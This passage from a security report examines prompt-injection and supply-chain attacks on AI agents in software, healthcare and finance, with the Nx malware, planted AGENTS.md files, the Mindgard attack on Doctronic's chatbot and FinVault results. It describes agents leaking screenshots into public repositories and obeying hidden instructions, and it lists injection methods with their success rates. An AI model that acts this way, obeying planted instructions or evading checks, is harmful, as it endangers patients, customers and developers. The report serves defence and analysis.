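The attack on Nx, a widely used build system, did far more damage. On 21 August 2025 the project added a workflow that could run text from a pull request's title as a command. Attackers used a crafted title to steal an npm token and published eight malicious versions, BeyondMachines reports. The versions were available for about four hours on 26 August, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's account of the incident.

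Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) describes how each version contained a script that searched the developer's computer for cryptocurrency wallets, login keys and tokens. The script uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. The Hacker News (2025) reports that GitGuardian, which looks for leaked credentials, found 1,346 of these repositories and 2,349 different secrets. Hive Pro puts the number of affected users at more than 1,700.

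The attackers got into Nx without needing an AI agent, then used agents to look for files worth stealing on victims' computers. The script started AI command-line tools that were already installed there, with their permission prompts switched off. Removing the agents would not have stopped the theft, because the script was already running with the developer's access.

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the Nx compromise at 9.6 out of 10, while the Cline compromise was rated low. In both cases, intruders stole an npm token. That they got in through text in a GitHub title is confirmed for Nx and likely for Cline. The ratings differ mostly because of what the intruders chose to publish, so a severity score given after an attack can understate the harm the same weakness could have allowed.

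The most recent of the three cases involved the marketplace run by Cursor, an AI code editor. On 29 October 2026, someone used Anthropic's verified account there to publish a tampered Claude Code extension. It was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

The extension collected details about the computer and tried to open a hidden route for remote login, as *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reports. The login step failed on most machines because it required administrator rights. Cursor temporarily shut the marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service. By 2 November neither company had explained how the intruder got access to the account, although an Anthropic employee denied that anyone had broken into Anthropic's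 own systems. The attackers used the agent's name and automatic updates to deliver ordinary malware, without fooling a model.

### How often planted instructions work

Tests by Forever Security give some idea of how often a coding agent obeys a malicious instruction file. In October 2026 the company described an AGENTS.md file it had found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it directed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change its settings, connect to an attacker's tool server and install a malicious package. Forever's product blocked the package.

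The researchers then reproduced the attack in an isolated environment, usually replacing the malware with a harmless program that opened a calculator. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. They also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, and the agent changed its settings as the file directed in about half of the tests. The new settings sent its traffic to the researchers' server, along with a login token that an attacker could use to take over the user's account.

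These figures do not show that Claude Code is safer than Codex, because the researchers used different files and counted different actions as success. The researchers also measured only the last part of the attack. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts the Downloads folder only after the user has worked there. A website can put a file in that folder without a click, as *A backdoored extension* notes, but agents would never read many of these files. The success rate across all attempts would therefore be lower than 90%, perhaps much lower.

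Khan's result has the same limitation. His injection worked every time against one model in one badly configured workflow, and other projects may not give their agents a shell or let strangers start them. Still, both sets of tests show that it is risky to rely only on the model to refuse malicious instructions once they have reached a trusted place.

### Agents used by attackers

Attackers also run agents, which increases the number of attacks and leaves victims less time to respond. This is a different problem from the hijacking of a company's own agent. In November 2026 Microsoft disclosed an intrusion by an agent built on ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool. The agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked secret and used it to sign in to a Microsoft cloud service. Five minutes after the search began, it was copying data from a store of passwords and keys, according to Help Net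 Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026). When some requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds.

GitGuardian tested a version of ARTEX on a simulated repository that contained nine credentials. The agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, including one that a developer had added and then deleted in the next change. It began looking within 13 seconds, even when asked only for a general security assessment. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test covers only discovery, but Microsoft's case shows that an agent can complete the later steps too. GitGuardian sells products that find leaked secrets, so it has an interest in making the threat look urgent.

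Speed matters because a leaked secret does no harm until someone finds and uses it. If that takes a week, a developer who notices the mistake the next morning can still revoke the secret in time, but if it takes five minutes, there is almost no chance of revoking it first.

### Leaks without an attacker

Coding agents can also expose private information while doing the job they were given. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. Developers had asked agents to prove that changes to a screen worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through a browser, but the agents worked from the command line, so some posted the screenshots in public repositories instead.

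At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the images included a utility company's billing records. The agent created the repository in the developer's personal account, where the manufacturer's security team did not see it. Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model. When the agent could not attach images from a private test project, it created a new public repository for them.

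A rule enforced outside the model that stopped agents from creating public repositories would have prevented many of these leaks. A filter for malicious text would not have prevented them, because there was no malicious text. The rule would also make it harder for a hijacked agent to publish stolen data.

### What version control, sandboxes and review can do

Software teams have better means of recovery than most industries. Version control, which records every change to the code, lets them restore old versions and lets investigators compare a suspicious release with the recorded code. After the February incident, Cline checked every release since December against its source code and publishing records and found no other unauthorised version. Teams can also distribute a fix quickly through the same automatic updates that spread a malicious version.

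This speed depends on someone noticing the problem. Khan's private report to Cline went unanswered for 39 days. The history can also be incomplete. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a conventional attack campaign that began on 10 November 2026 and showed no sign of a hijacked agent. The attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to put malware into other people's build pipelines, and it ran in more than 1,800 repositories. The attacker reversed each change within a minute and deleted the logs, often leaving only a skipped number in the list of workflow runs.

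Stolen secrets are harder to deal with. Nx revoked its npm publishing tokens on the night of the attack. Over the next day, it began requiring a second proof of identity for publishing and team approval before outsiders' contributions could start its pipelines. But Nx could not cancel the GitHub tokens stolen from its users. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that attackers began using those tokens on the evening of 28 August to make the users' private repositories public.

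Replacing every secret may still not be enough. In the November campaign, the malware also changed the settings of victims' AWS and Azure accounts so that the attacker could sign in without the stolen tokens. These changes remain in place until someone finds and undoes them.

Withdrawing a bad package also leaves existing copies in place. AWS removed version 1.84.0 of its assistant from distribution, but the malicious code remained on every computer that already had it until the user updated. For the tampered Claude Code extension, updating did not fully fix the problem, because the new version does not remove the settings the malware left behind.

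Sandboxes, which restrict the files and programs an agent can reach, reduce the damage it can do on the developer's own computer. Microsoft's MXC system, announced in 2026, can confine an agent to chosen folders or give it a separate virtual machine. Hackaday points out that agents often also hold tokens for email, cloud services and code repositories, and restricting local files does not limit what an agent can do with those tokens. Cline's agent ran on a temporary machine, but an attacker could escape it through the shared cache.

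In code review, a second person checks a proposed change before release. This would probably catch an obvious back door added by an agent, but it comes too late if the agent has run a malicious installation script while preparing the change. The malware in the November campaign forged passing results for automated checks to get past GitHub's rules for protected code. Developers can also pin a plugin to an exact version that someone has reviewed, but *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents that made this unreliable. The agents requested the pinned version without verifying that the code they received matched it.

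Permission prompts come earlier than code review and can stop a command before it runs, but only if the agent asks about the right commands. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that malicious files could lead its coding tools to run some commands without confirmation, and that invisible characters could hide part of the attack.

People also tire of being asked to approve commands. Claude Code offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves the approved command in a settings file, including any password in it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in copies of this file across 1,994 public repositories. The developers had approved each command, but probably few realised that they were also saving a password that might become public. Anthropic found that experienced users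 let Claude Code run without manual approval more often, which suggests that people will read fewer prompts as they get used to the tool.

Separating jobs is a stronger control than asking people to be more careful. An agent that reads strangers' issues does not need a shell, and a workflow that holds publishing tokens should not load files that such an agent can change. Khan recommends both limits, along with separate package names and credentials for nightly test versions, so that a stolen nightly token cannot publish a main release. The first two limits cause little inconvenience, since an agent can still label and answer issues without a shell, and a release build takes only a few minutes longer without a cache.

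Teams can also avoid keeping publishing tokens. Nx and Cline now use a system in which npm checks the identity of the publishing workflow, so there is no long-lived token for an attacker to steal. This protection depends on npm identifying the workflow correctly. In October 2026, Adebayo reported a weakness in that check affecting packages with about 10 million downloads (*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

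## Healthcare: private records and advice that people act on

Healthcare agents mostly handle conversations and documents, and most do not need the shell access that makes coding agents so useful to attackers. An attack on a healthcare agent is more likely to expose a patient's record, or change what a doctor or patient reads, than to run a program. People who act on the changed text may never learn that someone tampered with it.

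### Who can write into a medical system

Ambient scribes are among the fastest-spreading products. They listen to consultations and write the medical notes. Many physicians say the scribes cut paperwork, while insurers and regulators worry that they inflate bills by recording more diagnoses, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Other systems summarise records, chat with patients, renew prescriptions or prepare bills. Each of these products takes in text from different people.

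| Use | Who can write what it reads | What a successful attack could change |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taking | Anyone speaking in the room | The lasting record of the visit |
| Record summary | Referring clinics, imaging companies, and patients who hand in documents | What a doctor knows before making a decision |
| Patient chat | The patient, anyone sharing the account, and software in the patient's browser | Advice the patient may follow without seeing a doctor |
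| Prescription renewal | The patient, and pharmacies through their dispensing records | Whether a drug continues, and possibly its dose |
| Billing | Clinicians, and the scribe that drafts their notes | What an insurer or patient pays |

A hospital can't close off most of the ways an attacker could reach its AI agent, because it needs other clinics' records to treat people safely. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health* that an attacker could hide instructions in imported notes or scanned documents. Medical images can also carry hidden instructions. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that outside radiologists produce many of a hospital's scans and send them on a disc or through a server that may be poorly protected.

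These systems also use one another's output. A billing tool may read a scribe's note the same evening, and a summary tool reads it the next month as part of the record. False text can therefore outlast the conversation it came from, and by then it looks like the work of the clinician who signed the note.

### Stolen records and corrupted advice

In an example from Goh and colleagues, a user gets a poorly secured assistant to list every patient with HIV. The hospital can fix the flaw and warn the patients, but nobody can make the list private again. Goh and colleagues recommend least privilege and a separate chat memory for each patient, so that one person cannot retrieve another's history.

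Stealing records leaves signs to look for, because the agent has to read records it does not normally need and send them somewhere. Removing the sending tool would have stopped the attack on the office worker's inbox. An attack that corrupts the agent's advice needs no such tool, because the agent writes the bad advice into its usual summary, in the usual place, and a doctor or patient acts on it.

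This kind of harm is also hard to recognise in medicine because patients get worse for many reasons. A doctor whose patient bleeds while taking a blood thinner will probably suspect the drug or the disease before the software that recommended renewing the prescription. A hospital that looks only for data breaches could miss such cases.

Some corrupted advice would not look dangerous. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) includes several scenarios in which a model recommends red ginseng for conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure. A dishonest supplement seller would have an obvious motive to plant such advice, and few patients would think to report it as an attack.

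### How often false instructions change medical advice

Lee and colleagues wrote twelve patient conversations and ran them with three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each conversation had six turns, from the first complaint to follow-up advice. In half the runs, software added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. Some instructions used the patient's details to make a weak treatment seem reasonable. Others cited invented studies or guidelines to support a dangerous drug, such as thalidomide for a pregnant woman with nausea. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects.

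The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave it every time. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 conversations, but refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. The patient's question about safety in the fifth turn gave limited protection, since the unsafe advice was still present in the sixth turn of 75 conversations.

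In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this time with the hidden instructions in the first message. The attack worked in 14 of 15 runs. In the other run, Claude began to use the false material but then corrected itself. Five runs per model are too few to rank the models, but they show that the weakness was not limited to small, cheap ones.

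The attacker in these tests had a strong position. The second experiment simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that changed messages before they reached the model. Someone with that much control could perhaps change the answer on the screen without attacking the model. Attacking the model has the advantage that the model can keep supporting the false advice when the patient asks questions. The 94.4% figure does not show how often a hidden sentence in a referral letter would work, because an attacker using a letter could not choose where or when the text entered the conversation.

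Clusmann and colleagues tested 594 attacks through images. They collected 18 images of confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides, and asked four models to describe them. Each attack included an instruction to report that the organ was healthy, which they placed in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it. Some of the instructions were in tiny or faint letters that a person could easily overlook.

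| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate here reflects only the extra cancers missed because of the attack. Reka Core has a lower rate than GPT-4o, even though it missed more cancers under attack, because it already missed many without the attack. A hospital that compared only the success rates could choose the worse model. All four models missed a large share of cancers that doctors considered highly suspicious, so none was fit to read scans alone. The study shows that images can carry instructions, but it does not measure the risk from specialised products that hospitals use.

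Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and combining the two defences. None of these worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical instructions cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy was at a disadvantage because it received the same image with the same hidden text.

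In a third experiment, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) put the malicious instructions in the prompt that accompanied real patients' notes. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 88% of patients normally and 6% under attack. It also recommended dangerous drug combinations more often (61%, up from 1%), as well as MRI scans (94%, up from 30%). Unnecessary scans would cost money, and a reviewer could easily accept them because they might look like caution. GPT-4o was no more resistant to the attack than the older GPT-4.

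Yang and colleagues then trained models on examples of bad advice. These models also gave harmful recommendations, yet GPT-4o scored similarly on standard medical question sets whether it was trained on bad or clean examples. A hospital therefore can't rely on exam results to show that nobody has tampered with a supplier's model.

The newest models in these three studies date from 2025, and later ones may do better. The studies tested only the models' advice and did not let them search or change live records. Goh and colleagues argue that the possible harm grows with each permission, because an attacker could then make an agent alter a patient's record as well as misread it. Their argument is about design, and they do not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

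### The Doctronic chatbot

Doctronic, a New York startup, runs a public medical chatbot and a telehealth clinic. Patients talk to the chatbot before they see one of the clinic's doctors, and it writes a summary for the doctor to read. In January 2026 Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, tried to manipulate the chatbot. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes the attack, which was a direct prompt injection:

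1. The tester got the chatbot to treat the tester's messages as part of its own setup. It then disclosed its hidden instructions, which came to about 60 pages with those of its specialist sub-chats.
2. The tester supplied a notice from an invented regulator that tripled the standard starting dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. The notice was dated after the model's training data ended, so the chatbot treated it as an update.
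3. Posing as a patient with chronic back pain, the tester asked for the standard dose.
4. The summary for the doctor recommended 30 mg every 12 hours. It presented the dose as the chatbot's assessment, with no sign that the patient had supplied the figure.
5. Doctronic stored the summary as medical history and added it to the instructions for later chats. The false dose reappeared in a new conversation without a second attack.

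The last step is a small example of a corrupted record. Text from a user came back as part of the system's own background material, even if the user had deleted the original chat. Mindgard reported the flaws on 23 January. It says Doctronic's support system closed the case twice. Mindgard published its findings on 3 March.

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told MedCity News (*The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*) that unsafe text in a chat does not authorise a prescription, and that Mindgard had tested a different system from the one that renews prescriptions in Utah. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, Pavelle also said that all of Doctronic's programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin.

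Mindgard is right that what a patient types into the public chatbot shapes the summary a doctor receives under the chatbot's name. But the test does not show that a patient would have received OxyContin. Mindgard did not request a prescription, and it acknowledges that US doctors cannot prescribe the drug without an in-person consultation.

Doctronic has the stronger argument about the Utah system if the system works as Pavelle describes. Ordinary software takes the drug from the patient's existing prescriptions, compares it with a list of about 190 permitted drugs and checks the dose against an outside database. The model might still write that it was tripling a dose, but that would not change the prescription. These limits are outside the model, like those in CaMeL. The evidence for them comes from the company and the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic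 AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* confirms that the pilot has hard stops against dispensing controlled substances, and concludes that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

Those limits leave the model one important decision, whether to renew a permitted drug or send the patient to a doctor. The permitted drugs include blood thinners. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, notes that these can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. An attack that made the model ignore signs of bleeding could therefore harm a patient without changing the drug or the dose.

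A patient who wanted the drug could get much the same result by lying about the symptoms, which also works on human doctors. Pavelle also doubts that there is a large black market for statins, the cholesterol drugs on the list. The worrying attacker is therefore someone other than the patient. In the browser attack that Lee and colleagues simulated, the model would receive something different from what the patient entered, even if the patient answered every question honestly.

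The choice of records matters for the same reason. The pilot currently relies on a pharmacy database that lists the drugs each patient has received. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that this database omits information such as recent blood tests, new diagnoses and notes that a doctor has stopped a drug. The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health records or take a free telehealth appointment, without requiring either.

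Fuller records should improve decisions, but they would also bring in free text written by other clinics, where Goh and colleagues expect hidden instructions. Doctronic could reduce that risk by importing only fixed fields such as laboratory values and diagnosis codes. It would then lose some of the most useful information, since a doctor's reason for stopping a drug is often in the notes.

### What happened in the Utah pilot

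Utah exempted Doctronic from some state rules for 12 months, starting in January 2026. In the first phase, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that physicians will review prescriptions soon after they are issued in the second phase and a random sample in the third. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that physicians will review only a 10% sample in the second phase.

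Early accounts also differed on when physicians would begin reviewing fewer prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) refers to the first 250 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* refers to the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The difference affects how many prescriptions physicians check before the system works more independently. The state's letter gives no number and requires Doctronic to demonstrate consistent safety first.

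On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day, pointing out that physicians were still reviewing every decision. They still were in July, although the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

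During the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals, Fierce Healthcare reports. The system referred the remaining 28% of all cases to a physician, and the reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

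The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. After about three months, the state said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its physicians on a published risk scale and placed none above minor to moderate.

Much of the protection depends on the first phase. At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals in 1,000 requests. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and both physicians would decline to approve about 22. If physicians later checked a random 10% of renewals, they would see only about two of those 22 on average. A request for more information does not mean the renewal would have harmed the patient, but most of the doubtful cases would go through without anyone looking at them.

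The state can also learn very little about attacks from high agreement on ordinary cases. The models that Lee and colleagues tested gave unsafe advice in under 4% of normal conversations but in over 94% of attacked ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on renewals, denials, agreement with physicians and complaints. A manipulated renewal would stand out in those reports only if a physician or patient had already noticed something wrong.

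Utah now has a second pilot, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs and, like the first, excludes controlled substances. State officials have asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that outside evaluators will vet new applicants on technical as well as clinical grounds. That vetting could include adversarial testing like Mindgard's, run on the system that patients will use.

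### When a doctor's review works

Doctronic, the state and most of the researchers rely on clinicians to catch what software misses. Goh and colleagues would require a person to approve any high-impact action. In their example, an agent prepares discharge instructions and medication changes but cannot update the medication list until a clinician agrees. The hospital can then stop a harmful change, but only if the clinician recognises it.

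TechTarget notes that physicians in the Utah pilot used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. They could catch a bad conclusion drawn from accurate information. But if an attack removed a patient's report of bleeding, the physician would see what looked like a routine renewal and could reasonably approve it. The OxyContin summary would be easier to catch, because a doctor who knows the usual starting dose can see that 30 mg is too high.

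Time pressure makes even visible errors easier to miss. Mindgard found that Doctronic offered appointments within 10 to 15 minutes of booking, which leaves a doctor little time to study the summary. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that clinicians in ordinary primary care also often work through queues of refill requests with limited review of each patient, although it found little national data on how carefully they check. An AI system with the same quick review might be no worse than current practice on honest requests, but it gives an attacker a new way to influence many requests.

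A good record can also lead people to check an agent's advice less. Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans matched physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That figure alone gives too favourable an impression, because in a paper by the company's own scientists, its diagnoses matched doctors' in only 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. Neither figure measures how the system performs when someone deliberately tries to manipulate it.

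Doctors get almost no practice at spotting rare attacks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone has corrupted one summary in 10,000 and a doctor reads 50 a day. The doctor would see a corrupted one about once every 200 working days. By then, the doctor would have read thousands of sound summaries and would have good reason to trust the next one.

Physicians in the pilot asked for more information on 9% of proposed renewals, which is some evidence that they don't simply approve whatever the system recommends. However, they knew they were evaluating a new system under close public attention, and a busy clinic two years later may be less careful. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, hopes AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients. If those doctors also have to check the AI's work, they will either spend less time on each check or lose some of the time the AI saves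 them.

None of these tests measures how many corrupted summaries a doctor would catch. Lee and colleagues had no clinicians in their experiments, and Mindgard did not send its summary into a real consultation. A hospital could find out by adding a few false summaries to a practice queue and counting how many its doctors catch. Companies already test their staff similarly with fake phishing emails.

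Checks that use evidence from outside the conversation are harder to manipulate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has proposed such checks for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and for clopidogrel, which stops blood cells from clumping. A patient would receive an initial 30-day supply, see a physician at about 90 days for a kidney test, and have a review twice a year after that. Doctronic would need current laboratory results on file before releasing the drug. Malicious text in a chat could still hide a symptom, but it could not replace the blood test or the visit. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the permitted list.

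These checks reduce the convenience the pilot is meant to provide. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and another that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Requiring a visit for every drug could therefore harm patients who would otherwise have stayed on treatment. This is a reason to reserve the strictest checks for drugs like blood thinners, where one wrong renewal can be fatal.

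## Finance: a firm's own agents with power over money

Banks and insurers can give agents the same tools their staff use to pay, approve and trade. All the major US banks use agents in areas such as wealth management and payments, according to the Hindustan Times. A payments agent might read a supplier's invoice and pay it. A claims agent helps decide whether an insurer pays for a damaged car, and an onboarding agent checks the identity of new customers. A fraud-review agent sorts suspicious transactions into those to release and those to hold, and a trading agent buys and sells securities.

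An attacker who hijacks a coding agent often steals a password and still has to find a way to profit from it. In finance, the agent's tool call can itself be the theft, because a payment or an approved claim sends money straight to an account the attacker chose. Attacks on onboarding and fraud review take one more step, since a fake customer who passes the identity check still has to borrow money or file a claim. Both are quick once the account exists.

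### A refund to the wrong account

The European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), a group of European banks and insurers, gives a hypothetical example in *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026). Someone manipulates a customer-service agent that has a refund tool into sending a large sum to an outside account. The paper is a proposal on which EFR wants its members' comments.

EFR leaves the details of the manipulation open. With a direct prompt injection, the attack and EFR's defence could work like this:

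1. The attacker contacts the bank as a customer and asks for a refund. They claim that a manager has approved a large amount and that the money should go to a new account.
2. The model accepts the story and generates a call to the refund tool. The call contains the amount and an IBAN, the international number that identifies the receiving account.
3. Before the payment system acts on the call, a separate program called a policy engine checks it. The program blocks any refund that changes the IBAN or exceeds a limit the bank set in advance.
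4. The program also checks that the call comes from an agent with explicit permission to issue refunds.
5. The system logs the attempt and alerts staff, even though no money has moved.

The policy engine works because it checks an account number and an amount against values the bank already holds, without evaluating the attacker's story. Nothing in the conversation can change those values. Limits written into the agent's instructions would be weaker because the attacker's message could override them. EFR therefore advises firms not to rely on a language model's reasoning alone before a sensitive action.

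A check outside the model is no use if the agent can switch it off. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security test for financial agents, simulates a bank officer's agent that reviews international transfers. One of the agent's tools searches the sanctions lists, which name people and countries the bank must not pay. Another sends the money and has a setting that overrides the search result. An attacker who persuades the agent to use that setting gets the payment through even though the search worked correctly.

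EFR's rule also has gaps. A limit on each payment does not stop an attacker from asking for several smaller ones. In the same simulated bank, one attack has the agent split a $50,000 transfer into ten of $5,000 to avoid an automatic report to regulators. A bank can close this gap by also limiting the total an agent may send to one person, or to everyone, in a day. The agent could also get around the IBAN check if it can update customers' account details, by changing the stored IBAN and then issuing a refund to it.

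Dishonest customers can still talk the agent into small refunds to their own accounts, although the limits cap what the bank loses. Honest customers who have closed an old account will also have a harder time, because a member of staff will have to approve the new one.

### Card payments, instant transfers and cryptocurrency

If a bad payment gets past these checks, the chance of recovering the money depends heavily on how the agent sent it. Card payments are usually the easiest to reverse, because the cardholder can dispute a charge weeks later and the card company's rules let the cardholder's bank take the money back from the seller. This protects the person who paid by card, but it doesn't help a firm whose agent has sent a refund the firm did not owe.

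An instant transfer arrives within seconds, and the sender generally has no right to reverse it. The sending bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but a thief will try to move it before anyone asks. Cryptocurrency transfers are the hardest to undo. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) notes that transfers recorded on a blockchain are final. An exchange may freeze stolen coins that reach it, but there is no intermediary bank that can cancel the transfer.

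These differences can matter more than the attack's success rate. The bank's agent in the earlier worked example faced 20 successful attacks a year but lost only $20,000, because the bank stopped or reversed 95% of them. If the same agent paid in cryptocurrency and the bank could stop only half, the expected loss would rise to $200,000, the same as the coding agent's.

A firm can recover some of this protection by delaying the payment. EFR suggests a two-stage process for irreversible actions, in which the system prepares the payment and sends it only after every check has passed. A bank could also hold the first payment to any new account for a few hours, but customers would lose the speed they wanted from an instant transfer.

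### FinVault's simulated attacks

FinVault measures how often such requests succeed against models. Yang and colleagues based its 31 scenarios on real cases in which firms had broken financial rules, in areas including lending, insurance, payments and anti-money-laundering checks. Each scenario gives the agent tools and a database it can change. An attack therefore counts as successful when the agent takes a forbidden action, such as approving a loan above the customer's limit, or reveals protected information, and not when it merely writes something alarming.

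The scenarios contain 107 weaknesses, and the researchers attacked each one in eight ways, for a total of 856 attacks. Some attacks used fake system notices or ready-made tool commands. In others, the attacker asked the agent to play a role, posed a hypothetical case, encoded the request in a format such as Base64, or built up to it over several turns. In the remaining two types, which the researchers adapted to finance, the attacker impersonated someone in authority or claimed there was an emergency. Experts wrote the original attacks, language models produced variations, and security specialists checked the results.

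| Model | Attack success rate | Weaknesses exploited at least once, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 92 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 76 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 82 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 59 |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 57 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 28 |

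The right-hand column matters more if an attacker can keep trying. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted more than 93% of the attacks, but at least one of the eight methods worked on about a quarter of the weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse on single attempts but slightly better against an attacker who tries all eight methods. A bank that locks an account after two suspicious requests would face a rate closer to the one for single attempts.

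Simple stories often worked better than technical tricks. Averaged over the ten models, role-playing succeeded 33% of the time and encoded text 21%. The attacks adapted to finance fell in between, at 25% for false authority and 28% for emotional appeals. In one successful attack, the attacker described a large transfer as a system test that would move no real money, and the agent split the transfer into ten payments. In another case, an attacker posing as a colleague asked for final approval of a 1.5 million yuan loan to someone who earned 15,000 yuan a month. The agent refused because the loan exceeded the bank's limit.

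Yang and colleagues also tested three guard models, separate language models that flag suspicious messages. Llama Guard 4 caught the most attacks, 61%, but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 requests and ten are attacks. At those rates, the guard would catch about six attacks and interrupt almost 3,000 honest customers. The 30% figure comes from only 107 legitimate requests, but even a much lower rate would overwhelm the staff reviewing the flagged requests. EFR's check on the IBAN would interrupt far fewer people, because most customers want their refund in the account the bank already has.

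FinVault has important limits as a guide to real banks. Every attack comes in the user's own message, so the results don't measure the risk from instructions hidden in an invoice. A small privacy breach counts the same as an illegal transfer in the attack success rate, and the simulated tools may be easier to misuse than a bank's own.

The benchmark's comparison between types of financial work is doubtful too. Yang and colleagues report that insurance was the easiest area to attack for most models, with 65% of attacks succeeding against Qwen3-Max. But they list an insurance claims review under credit, while their "insurance" group contains supply-chain finance, online debt collection and trust products.

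The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may resist these attacks better, although Wang and Saxena cite 2026 tests in which indirect prompt injection still succeeded in 11% to 30% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Personal data from a simulated banking agent

Limits on payments don't stop an agent from giving away what it has read. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues tested this in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), using a fictitious agent that did online banking for a customer. They put a message, written as if from the customer, in the material the agent read while working. It asked the agent to email personal details, such as the account balance and home address, to an outsider.

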